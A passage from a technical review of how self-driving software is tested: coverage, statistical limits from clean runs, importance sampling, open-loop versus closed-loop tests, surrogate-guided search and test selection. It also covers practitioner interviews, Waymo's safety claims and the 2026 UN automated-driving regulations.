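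This is weak evidence against diversity itself. The score is based on the average curvature of the chosen roads, so a set of identical gentle bends could score the same as a mix of straight roads and sharp bends. The contest also gave the tools credit for every failed test, even if a hundred failures had the same cause. It did not count distinct faults, and a varied set of tests might find more of those while producing fewer failures.

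High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a car is safe. O'Kelly and colleagues write that the number of possible scenario configurations "casts serious doubt on any claims of coverage". Low coverage is more useful because it shows developers which untested conditions to add, such as rain at night.

### How much a clean record proves

Statistics can limit a car's failure rate without a list of conditions, provided that the tester draws the tests at random from the driving the car will actually do. After $n$ independent clean runs, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from the same formula as for the ten stop-sign runs, which becomes very simple when $n$ is large:

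$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 700 clean runs, the limit is $3/700$, or 0.43%, so the car could still fail about once in every 230 runs. One failure among the 700 would raise the limit to about 0.68%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, or 15,000 hours at half an hour each.

The rule would not apply to Ul Haq and colleagues' scenarios even if every drive had been safe, because they chose the scenarios to cover combinations of settings, not to match how often each combination occurs on real roads. If a system gave no wrong answers on 126 million frames, and we counted those as 1.25 million independent frames, we could put an upper limit of about 2.4 in a million on its share of wrong answers. We still could not put a limit on its crash rate, because we would not know how wrong answers relate to crashes.

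In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to road testing. They treated each mile as a run. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive without a death for

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

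to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

A safe car could easily fail this test. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so a car exactly as safe would drive that far without a death only 5% of the time. A car twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths and would drive that far without one 22% of the time.

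Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious events need less driving. Recorded injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so driving about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no higher than that.

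*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo based their estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated from the binomial distribution. It matters little for the estimate of 8.8 billion miles, because the normal distribution is a reasonable approximation with 96 expected deaths.

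Simulating ordinary traffic does not avoid the problem. At 25 miles per hour, driving 275 million miles takes 11 million hours, or about 1,250 years for one computer that simulates in real time. At the speed of the *AutoAgent0* runs, it would take about 17,000 years. A developer could use thousands of computers, but nearly all of the computing would simulate uneventful driving.

### Making rare events common

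Importance sampling reduces the waste. The tester makes dangerous events happen far more often than they do on the road, then corrects the result for the difference in frequency.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car hits one in ten of them, so the crash rate is 1 in 100,000 trips. In 1,000 ordinary simulated trips, the tester would probably not see a pedestrian step out at all.

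Now suppose the tester makes a pedestrian step out on half of the trips. About 50 of the 1,000 trips end in a crash. Each crash then receives a weight, which is the natural probability of the event divided by its probability in the test:

$$w = \frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002$$

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of trips:

$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00001$$

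This is the correct rate of 1 in 100,000, with a typical error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.3 million trips to be as precise.

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester exaggerates the wrong danger. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in 100,000 of the trips without a pedestrian, for some unrelated reason. This doubles the true crash rate. The test includes only 500 trips without a pedestrian, so the tester will almost certainly see none of these other crashes and will report half the true rate. If one did happen, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate roughly two-hundredfold. Over many repetitions of the whole test, the estimates would average out to the true rate, even though nearly all of them would be wrong.

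The weights must also be right. If the tester assumes that pedestrians step out on 1 trip in 10,000 but the true rate is 3 in 10,000, the estimate will be too low by a factor of three, however many trips the tester simulates.

### From one highway to a real test track

O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of highway in California, with five other vehicles around the car. They represented normal behaviour with neural networks trained to imitate human drivers recorded in highway traffic. They counted a drive as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small threshold, such as 0.14 seconds.

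A person cannot easily guess which dangers to exaggerate in such a scene, so the researchers used a search called the cross-entropy method. It simulates a batch of drives, keeps the most dangerous ones (1% in the main experiments), makes similar conditions more likely in the next batch, and repeats. The search favored conditions in which other vehicles boxed the car in and the vehicles behind it drove about 20% faster. The resulting tests produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as ordinary simulation.

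The saving is smaller once the search is included. For the system without cameras, the search used 500,000 drives (100 batches of 5,000), and the researchers then ran another 100,000 to estimate the danger. At the rarest threshold, the estimate had a standard error of 8.9 in a million. Ordinary simulation had a standard error of 14.1 in a million with 100,000 drives, which would fall to about 5.8 with 600,000. Using all 600,000 drives for ordinary simulation would therefore have given a more precise estimate in this case. A tester could make up for the extra drives by reusing the search result on several versions of the software, if they have similar weaknesses.

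For the camera-based system, the search used only 20,000 drives and the estimate used 50,000. Even counting the search, importance sampling was about 4.6 times as efficient as ordinary simulation at the rarest threshold. But its estimates were lower than those from ordinary simulation at all four thresholds, and at one of them less than half as high (19 dangerous drives per 100,000, against 43). The four comparisons use the same drives, so chance could explain why all four estimates were lower. Another possible explanation is that the search missed some kinds of danger.

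Feng and colleagues extended the approach to longer drives and more complicated roads. The vehicles around the car being tested behave normally most of the time. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and records how likely a human driver would have been to do the same. Most moments in traffic carry no risk, so the researchers removed them from the training data to let the network learn from the few that mattered. In one experiment, they removed 99.3% of the time steps.

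The table gives the number of drives needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Feng and colleagues' traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
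| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

The real car, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, drove on physical test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. The researchers calculated the figures of 25 million and 21 million ordinary tests from the estimated crash rate rather than running the tests. For the 400-metre highway, they did simulate 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. The crash rates from the two methods agreed, both overall and by type of crash, which is a much stronger check than O'Kelly and colleagues could make.

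Both studies depend on their model of normal traffic. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated crash rate from this cause will be half the true rate. The error would be hard to notice, because the manoeuvres that matter most are the rarest in recordings. Feng and colleagues' proof that their estimate is right on average also requires every possible crash to have some chance of happening in the test. They varied only two of the six layers, the road layout and the moving vehicles, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by fog, glare or a missing road sign.

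Many current benchmarks include rare situations without weighting them by how often they occur on the road. *AutoAgent0* reports that SimLingo succeeded on 79% of the ordinary routes in the Fail2Drive benchmark and 55% of the rare ones. An engineer can use these results to find weaknesses, but cannot turn them into a crash rate without knowing how common the rare situations are.

Even an accurate crash rate can hide risks, because it is an average. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that net failure rates don't show where risk is concentrated or whether it has shifted from one group to another. A car that halved total deaths but killed more pedestrians would pass a test based on the total. He also warns against comparing cars that drive only in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk conditions.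 RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths is such an average, because it covers all American roads and includes motorcycles and heavy lorries.

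## Can cheap tests replace or guide expensive ones?

If testers knew in advance which scenarios an open-loop test gets right, they could skip the simulation for those and save most of the computing time. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such scenarios but found none where the open-loop test was reliable enough. Other researchers have tried less ambitious approaches, either making the open-loop test a little more like a drive or using it to choose which drives to simulate.

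### Rules for skipping the simulation

Ul Haq and colleagues began their search with the 90 scenarios they had tested both ways. They used a random forest (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees) to find which of the 32 scene settings were most closely related to whether the two tests agreed. This left six settings for the steering network Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda. They then ran more scenarios with new combinations of these settings and used a rule-learning program to turn the results into rules such as "if the road is curved, the tests disagree". Finally, they generated new scenarios that matched each rule until they knew its accuracy to within 10 percentage points.

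| Network | The tests agree if | Accuracy at first | Accuracy with more scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | The road is straight and the ground is paved | 90% | 71% |
| Autumn | The road is not curved and has no dashed line at the kerb | 65% | 61% |
| Komanda | It is raining and there are no buildings | 76% | 59% |
| Chauffeur | The car's fog lights are on | 59% | 58% |
| Chauffeur | The road is curved | 70% | 55% |

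All five rules lost accuracy in the last step, probably because the program had picked conditions that happened to fit a small number of scenarios. A tester who relied on the best rule would still get the wrong verdict 29% of the time. In nearly all of these errors, the tester would probably pass an unsafe drive, as in the original comparison.

The rules also differed between networks. Komanda uses the whole image, so weather and buildings affect it, while Autumn and Chauffeur rely mostly on the road. Chauffeur steers badly on curves even in single images, so it often fails both tests there. Autumn looks accurate on images of curves but drives unsafely on them in simulation, and the rule that its two tests disagree on curves was right 95% of the time. That rule helps identify roads where a good image score doesn't show that the network will drive safely.

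A tester would therefore have to repeat the search for each network. Measuring one rule's accuracy to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 scenarios, or 40 hours of simulation at half an hour each. The search could easily use more simulation time than it saves.

### Giving more weight to uncertain frames

The cheapest improvement leaves the test in open loop and changes how it averages the errors. Aich and colleagues reasoned that a network is most likely to cause an accident where it is unsure what to do. To measure this, they run the network several times on the same image, each time switching off a different random selection of its units. If the outputs vary widely, the network is unsure. In its simplest form, their score is

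$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\gamma}\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the error on frame $i$, $u_i$ is the variance of the repeated outputs, and $\gamma$ sets how much the variance counts. With $\gamma = 1$, an error on a frame with a variance of 4 counts 16 times as much as the same error on a frame with a variance of 0.25. The full measure adds up several such averages, with a tuned weight for each.

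The new measure has a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier measure, which is the improvement of "over 13%" that the paper reports. The new measure accounts for 48% of the variance in driving score across the 82 networks, up from 37%. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers measured uncertainty with several separately trained networks instead of one network with units switched off, but a tester then has to train and run all of those networks.

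The researchers had created some of the 82 networks by switching off units, so the measure might simply detect which ones they had impaired. Another of their tests makes this less likely. When they applied one network's uncertainty weights to all the others, the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on which network supplied the weights. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from finding frames that are hard for all these networks.

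The method needs no labels for surrounding objects and no map. But all it retains from a full mission is a better idea of which moments matter, and it can't show whether the car recovers from an error. It also gives little weight to confident mistakes. If a network makes exactly the same steering error every time, the variance is close to zero and the error barely affects the score.

### Extra views rendered in advance

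NAVSIM's second version tests recovery, but only once per scene. As *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* explains, the developers prepare the extra camera views before they test any system. They choose points around the human driver's position four seconds into the scene, spaced every half metre sideways, up to 2 metres, and every 5 metres along the road. They give each point a plausible heading and recent motion, taken from a similar human drive. They then render the camera images from a 3D reconstruction of the street.

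During the test, the system first plans four seconds of driving from the recorded images. A simple simulation works out where the car would end up, with other vehicles reacting to it. The system then plans again from each of the prepared views, and the views closest to where the car ended up count most. A view at distance $d$ has the weight

$$w = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. If distances are in metres, a view half a metre away counts 29% as much as one at exactly the right place, and a view 1 metre away counts less than 1%. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average from the second stage, so a good first plan that leads to a position the system can't handle receives a low score.

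The developers compared the method's results with 8-second closed-loop drives for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, up from 0.83 with a single stage, and the method needed about one-sixth as many interactions with the simulated environment. A tester can also process all the views in parallel because they are ready in advance, whereas a simulation must finish each step before starting the next.

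The result supports the two-stage design, but it doesn't show that the rendered images are good enough for a camera-based system, because the planners in this comparison received the true positions of surrounding objects instead of images.

The second stage also leaves out many of the positions that would give a car the most trouble. The developers discard starting points where the car is already in a collision, off the road or breaking certain traffic rules, and motion histories whose heading differs from the human driver's by more than 20 degrees. These limits keep the scenes plausible, but they may exclude a car that has drifted badly over several decisions. Two plans are also too few to show errors building up slowly or a car that stops and never sets off again.

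### Feeding realistic mistakes to a planner

A perception error model allows closed-loop testing without images. It takes the simulator's exact list of object positions, then removes some objects and slightly shifts others to imitate the errors of real perception software. The planner and controller drive the car using this altered list. Wang and colleagues used a simple version in their stop-sign study, deleting detections at random.

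Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built more detailed models from real data. They ran Apollo's perception software on 1,000 recorded scenes from nuScenes, using the camera, the lidar or both, and compared its output with the human labels. They then divided the area around the car into zones. For each zone and level of visibility, they estimated how likely the software is to detect an object, given whether it detected the object at the previous step, and how far off the detected position tends to be.

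Taking the previous step into account matters because misses can cluster. Suppose one model detects an object with a probability of 60% at every step, whatever happened before. Another has a 90% chance of keeping an object it has just detected and a 15% chance of finding one it has just missed. Both detect the object 60% of the time in the long run, but the average gap lasts 1.7 steps in the first model and 6.7 in the second. At two steps a second, as in the nuScenes labels, those gaps last 0.8 and 3.3 seconds, in which a car moving at 10 metres a second covers 8 and 33 metres.

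Piazzoni and colleagues then ran Apollo 500 times in each of three scenarios with each of the three models. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the car with the camera model could not drive safely, although it detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two did. Its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this difference. In a scenario with a pedestrian and a slower vehicle ahead, all three versions did better because the car slowed down for the vehicle.

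Error models can also help find the mistakes that a planner handles worst. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate a modern detector's errors more faithfully than earlier models had. The errors it generated raised a planner's collision rate by up to 85%. This was a stress test, so the result indicates how badly plausible errors can affect the planner but gives little information about how often they would on an ordinary drive.

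Replacing the perception software with a model of its errors keeps feedback, planning and control in the test, but includes only the errors that somebody put into the model. Piazzoni and colleagues' model never reports an object that isn't there, so it cannot make the car stop for one. It also handles each object separately, although glare could hide a cyclist and a traffic light at the same moment. To confirm that such a model is good enough, a tester would have to show that the car behaves the same way with the model as with its real perception software, which means driving a real car. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that checking only the size and distribution of the errors is easier but less convincing.

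### Predicting which simulations to run

Other methods keep the full simulation but run it less often. The tester trains a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict how a simulation would end. A search program then tries many scenarios on the surrogate and sends only the most promising ones to the simulator.

SAMOTA, a method that Haq and colleagues published in 2022, uses surrogate models to estimate how serious a safety violation would be without running the high-fidelity simulator, according to *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022). *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) describes two stages. SAMOTA first trains surrogates on the scenarios already simulated and uses them to search the whole range of possibilities for the worst case of each kind. It then groups the promising scenarios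 and trains a separate surrogate for each group to search more finely nearby.

It is more serious for the surrogate to wrongly predict a safe drive than to wrongly predict a crash. A wrongly predicted crash wastes one simulation, but a wrongly predicted safe drive leads the tester to skip the simulation that would have revealed the crash.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues argue that predicting how a whole driving system will behave is unnecessarily hard. Their tool predicts only whether a scenario would get the same verdict in a simple simulator as in a detailed one. They run a sample of scenarios in both and train a classifier on the results. During the search, each new scenario runs in the simple simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with enough confidence, and in the detailed one otherwise.

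Using a classifier to choose between a detailed simulator and a simpler one found 2.1 times as many failures as searching with the detailed simulator alone, and 1.6 times as many as a search with surrogates, counting only failures confirmed in the detailed simulator. It also ran 31% fewer detailed simulations than the search that used only the detailed simulator. Choosing between the simulators at random did not give the same benefit, so the classifier's choices contributed to the improvement. These figures are averages over six runs of each method. Training the classifier also required running scenarios in both simulators before the method could reduce the number of detailed simulations.

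Ul Haq and colleagues had also tried to predict agreement, with much less success. Their task was harder, because one of their two tests had no feedback, whereas both simulators in *SimFusion* let the car drive. They also had to consider 32 scene settings, compared with three to 11 in *SimFusion*. The biggest difference may be how accurate the prediction had to be. A search can tolerate a classifier that is often wrong, as long as the search finds more failures overall, but a tester who wants to skip a simulation and trust the simpler test's result needs the prediction to be right nearly every time.

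A learned search does not always beat random testing. Giamattei and colleagues showed that one such method did no better than random changes, then redesigned it to use a single goal instead of several that could conflict, and a neural network instead of a lookup table. The new version beat random testing in most scenarios. Random testing is easy to run, so any claim that a learned search saves time should include it as a comparison.

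### Short drives first, longer drives later

Perception-guided fuzzing uses errors in perception to decide which drives to spend more time on. Fuzzing means repeatedly altering a test and keeping the changes that look useful. To search for perception failures in Apollo, Pham and colleagues started with ten simple scenes and changed them by adding, removing, moving or turning a vehicle, pedestrian or animal, or by changing its speed. Apollo drove each new scene for five seconds while the researchers compared its list of detected objects with the true list.

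They ran 1,200 of these short drives. With camera and lidar combined, Apollo typically detected a vehicle in 80% of frames but a pedestrian in only 30%. The researchers then chose drives in which Apollo had missed objects, or detected ones that weren't there, close to the car or its path, and extended those drives to 45 seconds. They found 11 bad outcomes, including eight collisions. In one, the car turned left into a deer that Apollo had never detected. In another, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only 45% of frames during the four seconds before the crash, and didn't detect the person reliably until half a second before impact, too late to stop.

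The 1,200 short drives amount to 1.7 hours of simulated driving, whereas running them all for 45 seconds would have taken 15 hours. It is less clear how much the selection helped, because the researchers did not also extend a random sample of the short drives to see how many crashes they would have found without selecting.

The measure used to guide the search also matters. In some runs, the researchers kept changes that activated new neurons in the detectors, and in others they kept changes that increased the number of missed objects. The two searches put objects in quite different places, and activating more neurons did not lead to more missed objects, so neuron coverage is a poor substitute for measuring errors directly. It was also slow to calculate, so the researchers had to run the simulator at a fifth of normal speed.

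### Choosing from tests that already exist

Developers usually have many tests from earlier versions of the software and want to know which ones to repeat after a change. They can run only some of them, or rank them all and run the most promising first.

Recorded drives contain a lot of repetition. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes each frame by its features, uses those features to split a recording into segments, and shortens the list of segments. It then prioritizes segments that cover different kinds of driving scene.

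Ali's 2025/26 doctoral thesis, *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, applied a similar idea to 32,580 simulated roads. Ali divided the roads into straight sections, left bends and right bends, then grouped sections that had similar shapes and were driven similarly, based on how much the car's speed, steering and turning rate varied and how far it was from the lane centre. Ali then selected up to three sections from each group and chose a small set of roads that included them all.

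| Steering network | Roads dropped | Failures retained |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 89% | 73% |
| Chauffeur | 88% | 75% |

A full run takes over 100 hours, so each later run would save about 90 hours but miss about a quarter of the known failures. Random choice would do much worse, because a random 11% of the roads contains 11% of the failures on average. (The thesis lists far lower figures for random choice, such as 0.17% for picking 147 roads out of 973. The correct figure for that case is 15%.)

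The method can't save anything until the software has driven the full set of roads once, because its measures of driving come from simulation. When Ali selected roads by shape alone, the selected roads contained less than 22% of DAVE-2's failures. Selecting by shape alone is the only version available for software that has never driven the full set.

Using measures from the complete run may also make the results look better than they would be in practice. One measure used to choose the roads is distance from the lane centre, which partly records the failure itself, because a car that leaves its lane is far from the centre. The ranking also gives extra points to roads on which the car failed before. In one group of roads with 19 failures, the first ten roads in the ranking were all failures. Favouring past failures is a good way to check whether a known problem has been fixed, but it doesn't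 test whether the method finds new problems after a change.

Choosing roads for one network based on the other's driving is a fairer test. Ali reports that this retained 70% of DAVE-2's failures and 74% of Chauffeur's, compared with 78% for each network when the choice used its own driving. The losses are fairly small, but the exact percentages are doubtful because the counts behind them include five repeated rows. On average, the two networks shared only about 40% of the failures that their selections found.

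Birchler and colleagues' 2025 contest used the same collection of roads. They ranked tools mainly by how many of the selected tests failed, which doesn't show how many failures each tool missed. On average, the tools chose from about 181 tests in each group, and 38% of randomly chosen tests failed, which suggests that each group contained roughly 69 failures.

| Method | Share of tests chosen | Chosen tests that failed | Estimated share of failures found |
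|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 37% | 80% | 80% |
| Graph Selector | 40% | 54% | 56% |
| Random choice | 49% | 38% | 49% |
| DETOUR | 38% | 47% | 46% |
| CertiFail | 26% | 52% | 36% |
| DRVN Tool | 8% | 74% | 15% |

DRVN Tool had the second-highest share of failures among the tests it selected, but it selected so few tests that it missed about 85% of the failures. It would suit a developer who wants a quick warning that something is wrong, while ITS4SDC is better for a developer who wants to find most of the problems.

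About 38% of tests failed in the contest's data, but Ali's two networks, which drove in a different simulator, failed on only about 1% of the same roads. Selecting tests based on one system's failures can therefore be of little use for testing another.

### What happens to the failures a filter drops

Suppose a tester has 1,000 scenarios, 50 of which would end in failure, and each takes half an hour to simulate. Simulating them all takes 500 hours. A filter processes the whole set in 5 hours and flags 90 scenarios, which take another 45 hours to simulate. Of these, 40 fail, so the tester has found 80% of the failures in a tenth of the time.

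The other ten failures are among the 910 scenarios that nobody simulated. How much this matters depends on why the filter missed them. Suppose the software has five faults, each causing ten failures. If the filter misses two failures from each fault, the tester still finds all five faults, and fixing them will probably prevent the ten missed failures too.

But the filter could also catch every failure from four of the faults and none from the fifth. The tester would again see 40 failures, with no sign of the fifth fault. If the tester spent the 450 saved hours on nine more sets of 1,000 scenarios, the total would rise to about 400 failures, all from the same four faults.

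The only way to tell these cases apart is to simulate some of the scenarios that the filter rejected, chosen at random. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten missed failures, the tester needs a sample of $n$ scenarios, where

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{910}\right)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

This gives about 236 scenarios, or 118 hours. The whole procedure then takes 168 hours, a third of the time needed to run every scenario. A sample of 100 would take 50 hours, but it would have about a 31% chance of missing all ten failures. Even if no scenario in that sample failed, up to about 3% of the rejected scenarios could still fail. At 3%, the filter would have missed 27 failures and found only 60% of the total instead of 80%.

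Filtering is safest when it only changes the order of the tests and the tester eventually runs them all, because a poor filter can then delay finding a failure but can't cause the tester to miss it. It is also fairly safe when the filter measures the direct cause of the failures being sought. For example, a search for crashes caused by undetected pedestrians can reasonably begin with scenes in which the detector misses pedestrians. A developer can also use a cheap test to reject a clearly bad version of the software before simulating it, because wrongly rejecting a version wastes some work but puts nobody at risk.

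Using an open-loop score to decide which drives are safe enough to skip is much riskier. In the comparison by Ul Haq and colleagues, simulating only the drives that failed the image test would have found 33% of the unsafe drives while running 28% of the simulations, barely better than choosing at random. The filter would have skipped the drives in which small errors built up, because each frame looked fine on its own.

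Filters trained on the results of complete drives can do better, because their training data counts a drive that slowly goes wrong as a failure. They can still miss new kinds of failure, which a software change can create. For example, Autoware froze during a lane change because extra traffic made its detector slower, though no less accurate. A filter based on detection errors would have rejected that scenario, and one trained on drives simulated on a faster computer might have done so too. To find such failures, a tester has to simulate some complete missions that no filter has chosen, and repeat this after every major change to the software or the computer it runs on.

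## How do companies and regulators decide what is enough?

Companies have no formula for deciding when to stop testing. They combine several kinds of test and then make a judgement. Under the newest international rules, regulators mostly examine the reasoning behind that judgement instead of applying one test that every car must pass. In two studies from 2026, teams led by the software engineering researcher Qunying Song asked practitioners how they work and what they lack.

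### How engineers choose where to run a test

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies for about an hour each. Three worked in China, two in Sweden, and one each in Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. Five worked for large vehicle manufacturers.

Companies and regulators choose a test by what they need to find out. Parking and motorway driving, for example, need different scenarios and different pass criteria. Simulation may be enough to check some of the software's functions, but detecting a failing part or a delayed signal requires real hardware or a real vehicle. Two interviewees said they move tests into simulation where they can, because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Faults are also easier to isolate in the earlier, simpler stages of testing, and engineers return to those stages when the software changes.

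Interviewees found perception especially hard to test in simulation. Light, shadows, reflections and the sensors' behaviour all affect what the software detects, and reproducing them accurately is difficult or costly. A simulator good enough for testing a planner may therefore be unsuitable for testing a camera system. The end-to-end network in the small-car experiments had the same problem.

Leaving perception out of the simulation is also becoming less practical. One chief engineer said that lists of objects were often enough for rule-based software, but that learned systems increasingly depend on large amounts of sensor data. Interviewees said that newer simulators rebuild scenes from recordings, but that materials, reflections and objects that change shape are still difficult to simulate.

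The network in the car may also differ from the one the developers tested. Engineers often have to convert and compress a network to fit the car's computer, and one interviewee said that it may then behave differently. Companies respond by running the simulations again. A single-frame test could be an easy first check, because engineers can run the same stored images through both versions and compare the outputs without labels. They would have to run the test on the car's own computer to find delays as well.

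Two interviewees said schedules and equipment shortages can reduce test coverage or force a team to accept known limitations. Before a full-vehicle test, engineers may have to fit cameras, positioning equipment and devices that read the car's internal signals. Some critical failures appear only occasionally and will not recur under the same conditions, so testers, system owners and suppliers may all have to work on a single failure. No interviewee had a general solution to this.

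### When engineers stop testing

The interviewees named no single threshold for having tested enough. One compares results with requirements set before testing. Two use measures of performance and coverage to decide whether to continue, and two rely partly on experience when the answer is unclear. One described releasing software in stages, each with a mileage target. Another treats certification tests as the minimum and human driving statistics as the higher standard.

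One interviewee sets out the safety argument in goal structuring notation, a kind of diagram in which a broad claim, such as "the car is safe", is supported by narrower claims and finally by test results. The diagram makes gaps in the argument easier to see, but it does not determine how safe is safe enough, which the interviewee said remains a hard question that may involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement. Mileage targets do not answer that question either, since no practical amount of test driving before release could show that the car's death rate is as low as a human driver's.

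These findings come from a convenience sample of nine interviewees, seven of whom the researchers found through personal contacts or earlier collaborations. The researchers did not check the interviewees' accounts against company records or watch any tests. Later interviews added few new themes, which suggests that the main points are fairly common among companies like these. But even a random sample of nine would have a 13% chance ($0.8^9$) of missing a practice that a fifth of companies use. None of the interviewees worked in the United States. Some companies may well have a numerical threshold that this study did not find.

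### What one carmaker's engineers thought of the research

*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with 21 practitioners at one large, unnamed carmaker. (Two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars.) Four practitioners proposed 12 questions for research to answer, and five practitioners rated them from 1 to 5.

Two questions tied for the highest average rating, 4.4: how an end-to-end design changes the way a company should test, and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. How to establish that a simulator is credible came next, at 4.2. This difference means little because, with only five raters, one person changing a rating by one point moves the average by 0.2. Three questions about measuring coverage in general scored only 2.8 to 3.2.

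The researchers then searched for papers on the two top questions and kept 17. Sixteen were about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one about whether testing is complete. Engineers who test end-to-end systems therefore have many published ways to look for failures, but little guidance on how much testing is enough.

The practitioners also judged how useful each method would be in their own company. Six of their responses show what they valued.

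| Method | Practitioners' view |
|---|---|
| Calculate the hardest situation that a car could still handle | Highly valuable, because software versions differ most near the limit |
| Put a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's clothes | Highly relevant, because they had seen clothing colours cause missed pedestrians |
| Alter lane markings realistically in an image | Valuable for tracing how a perception error affects the planned path |
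| Change pixels throughout a video | Doubtful, because a real camera might never record such images |
| Train a program to provoke rule violations | Hard to interpret, and possibly unrealistic |
| Search for deadlocks between self-driving cars | Less urgent than collisions |

These engineers were open to image tests but wanted the changes to be ones that could happen on a road. They valued a test on altered lane markings partly because it could show how the planner responds to the error. The program in the fifth row is the learning method that Giamattei and colleagues found no better than random testing. The carmaker's engineers separately objected that breaking a rule, such as a speed limit, does not make a scenario realistic.

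Many of the company's scenarios are recorded drives that engineers cannot freely search or alter, and its systems cannot yet run large numbers of arbitrary simulations. A search method that needs thousands of modified drives is therefore of little immediate use to the company, even if it performs well in a research paper.

Both studies found that scenarios must be realistic and that nobody has a reliable way to tell when coverage is sufficient. They differ mainly in emphasis. The interviewees talked more about unstable test systems, missing vehicle logs and unclear release criteria, while the carmaker's engineers were most concerned about end-to-end software. The methods may explain the difference, because the interviews covered everyday testing and the review collected questions that research might answer. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the agreement is not fully independent.

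### What Waymo says about its own tests

One interviewee complained that developers rarely publish comparable results or describe their sensors and test procedures. Waymo has described its approach in more detail, but the claims below are its own.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists three kinds of whole-system testing: simulation, driving on closed courses and driving on public roads. Tests of components and subsystems supplement them. Researchers who study attacks on self-driving cars, by contrast, test components far more often than whole systems.

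Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes 12 criteria that guide the decision to release its software. The criteria cover performance in the intended use and location, the handling of known risks, and monitoring to catch new ones, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). Waymo says that no single measure or method can establish safety, and that the industry has not agreed on how a company should show that it is ready. To check a particular release decision, outsiders would need the pass marks and results as well as the criteria.

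Waymo's *Passenger Safety Plan Update* (2024), filed in California that January, reported tens of millions of autonomous miles on public roads and tens of billions in simulation, or roughly a thousand simulated miles for each real one. The simulated total exceeds the mileage RAND said was needed to estimate a death rate precisely, but it could support such an estimate only if the simulated miles matched ordinary traffic and the simulator accurately reproduced real driving.

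The filing also cites a safety comparison based on 7.1 million driverless miles. At the average American rates that RAND used, people driving that far would cause five or six recorded injuries and about 0.08 deaths. The comparison could therefore provide some evidence about injuries, but almost none about deaths.

### What the new UN rules ask for

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations voted for two largely similar sets of rules on automated driving. One is a UN Regulation, under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, for a separate group of countries that includes the United States.

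Neither takes effect everywhere at once. A notice from the United Nations (2026) explains that the UN Regulation must first pass a six-month period for objections. The UN received the text on 28 July 2026, so this period cannot end before late January 2027. For the Global Technical Regulation, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so must give the reason in writing. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator.)

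GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the main requirements of the Global Technical Regulation. A manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks
- test the car in simulation, on a track and in real traffic
- write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable
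- monitor the cars and report on their safety after release

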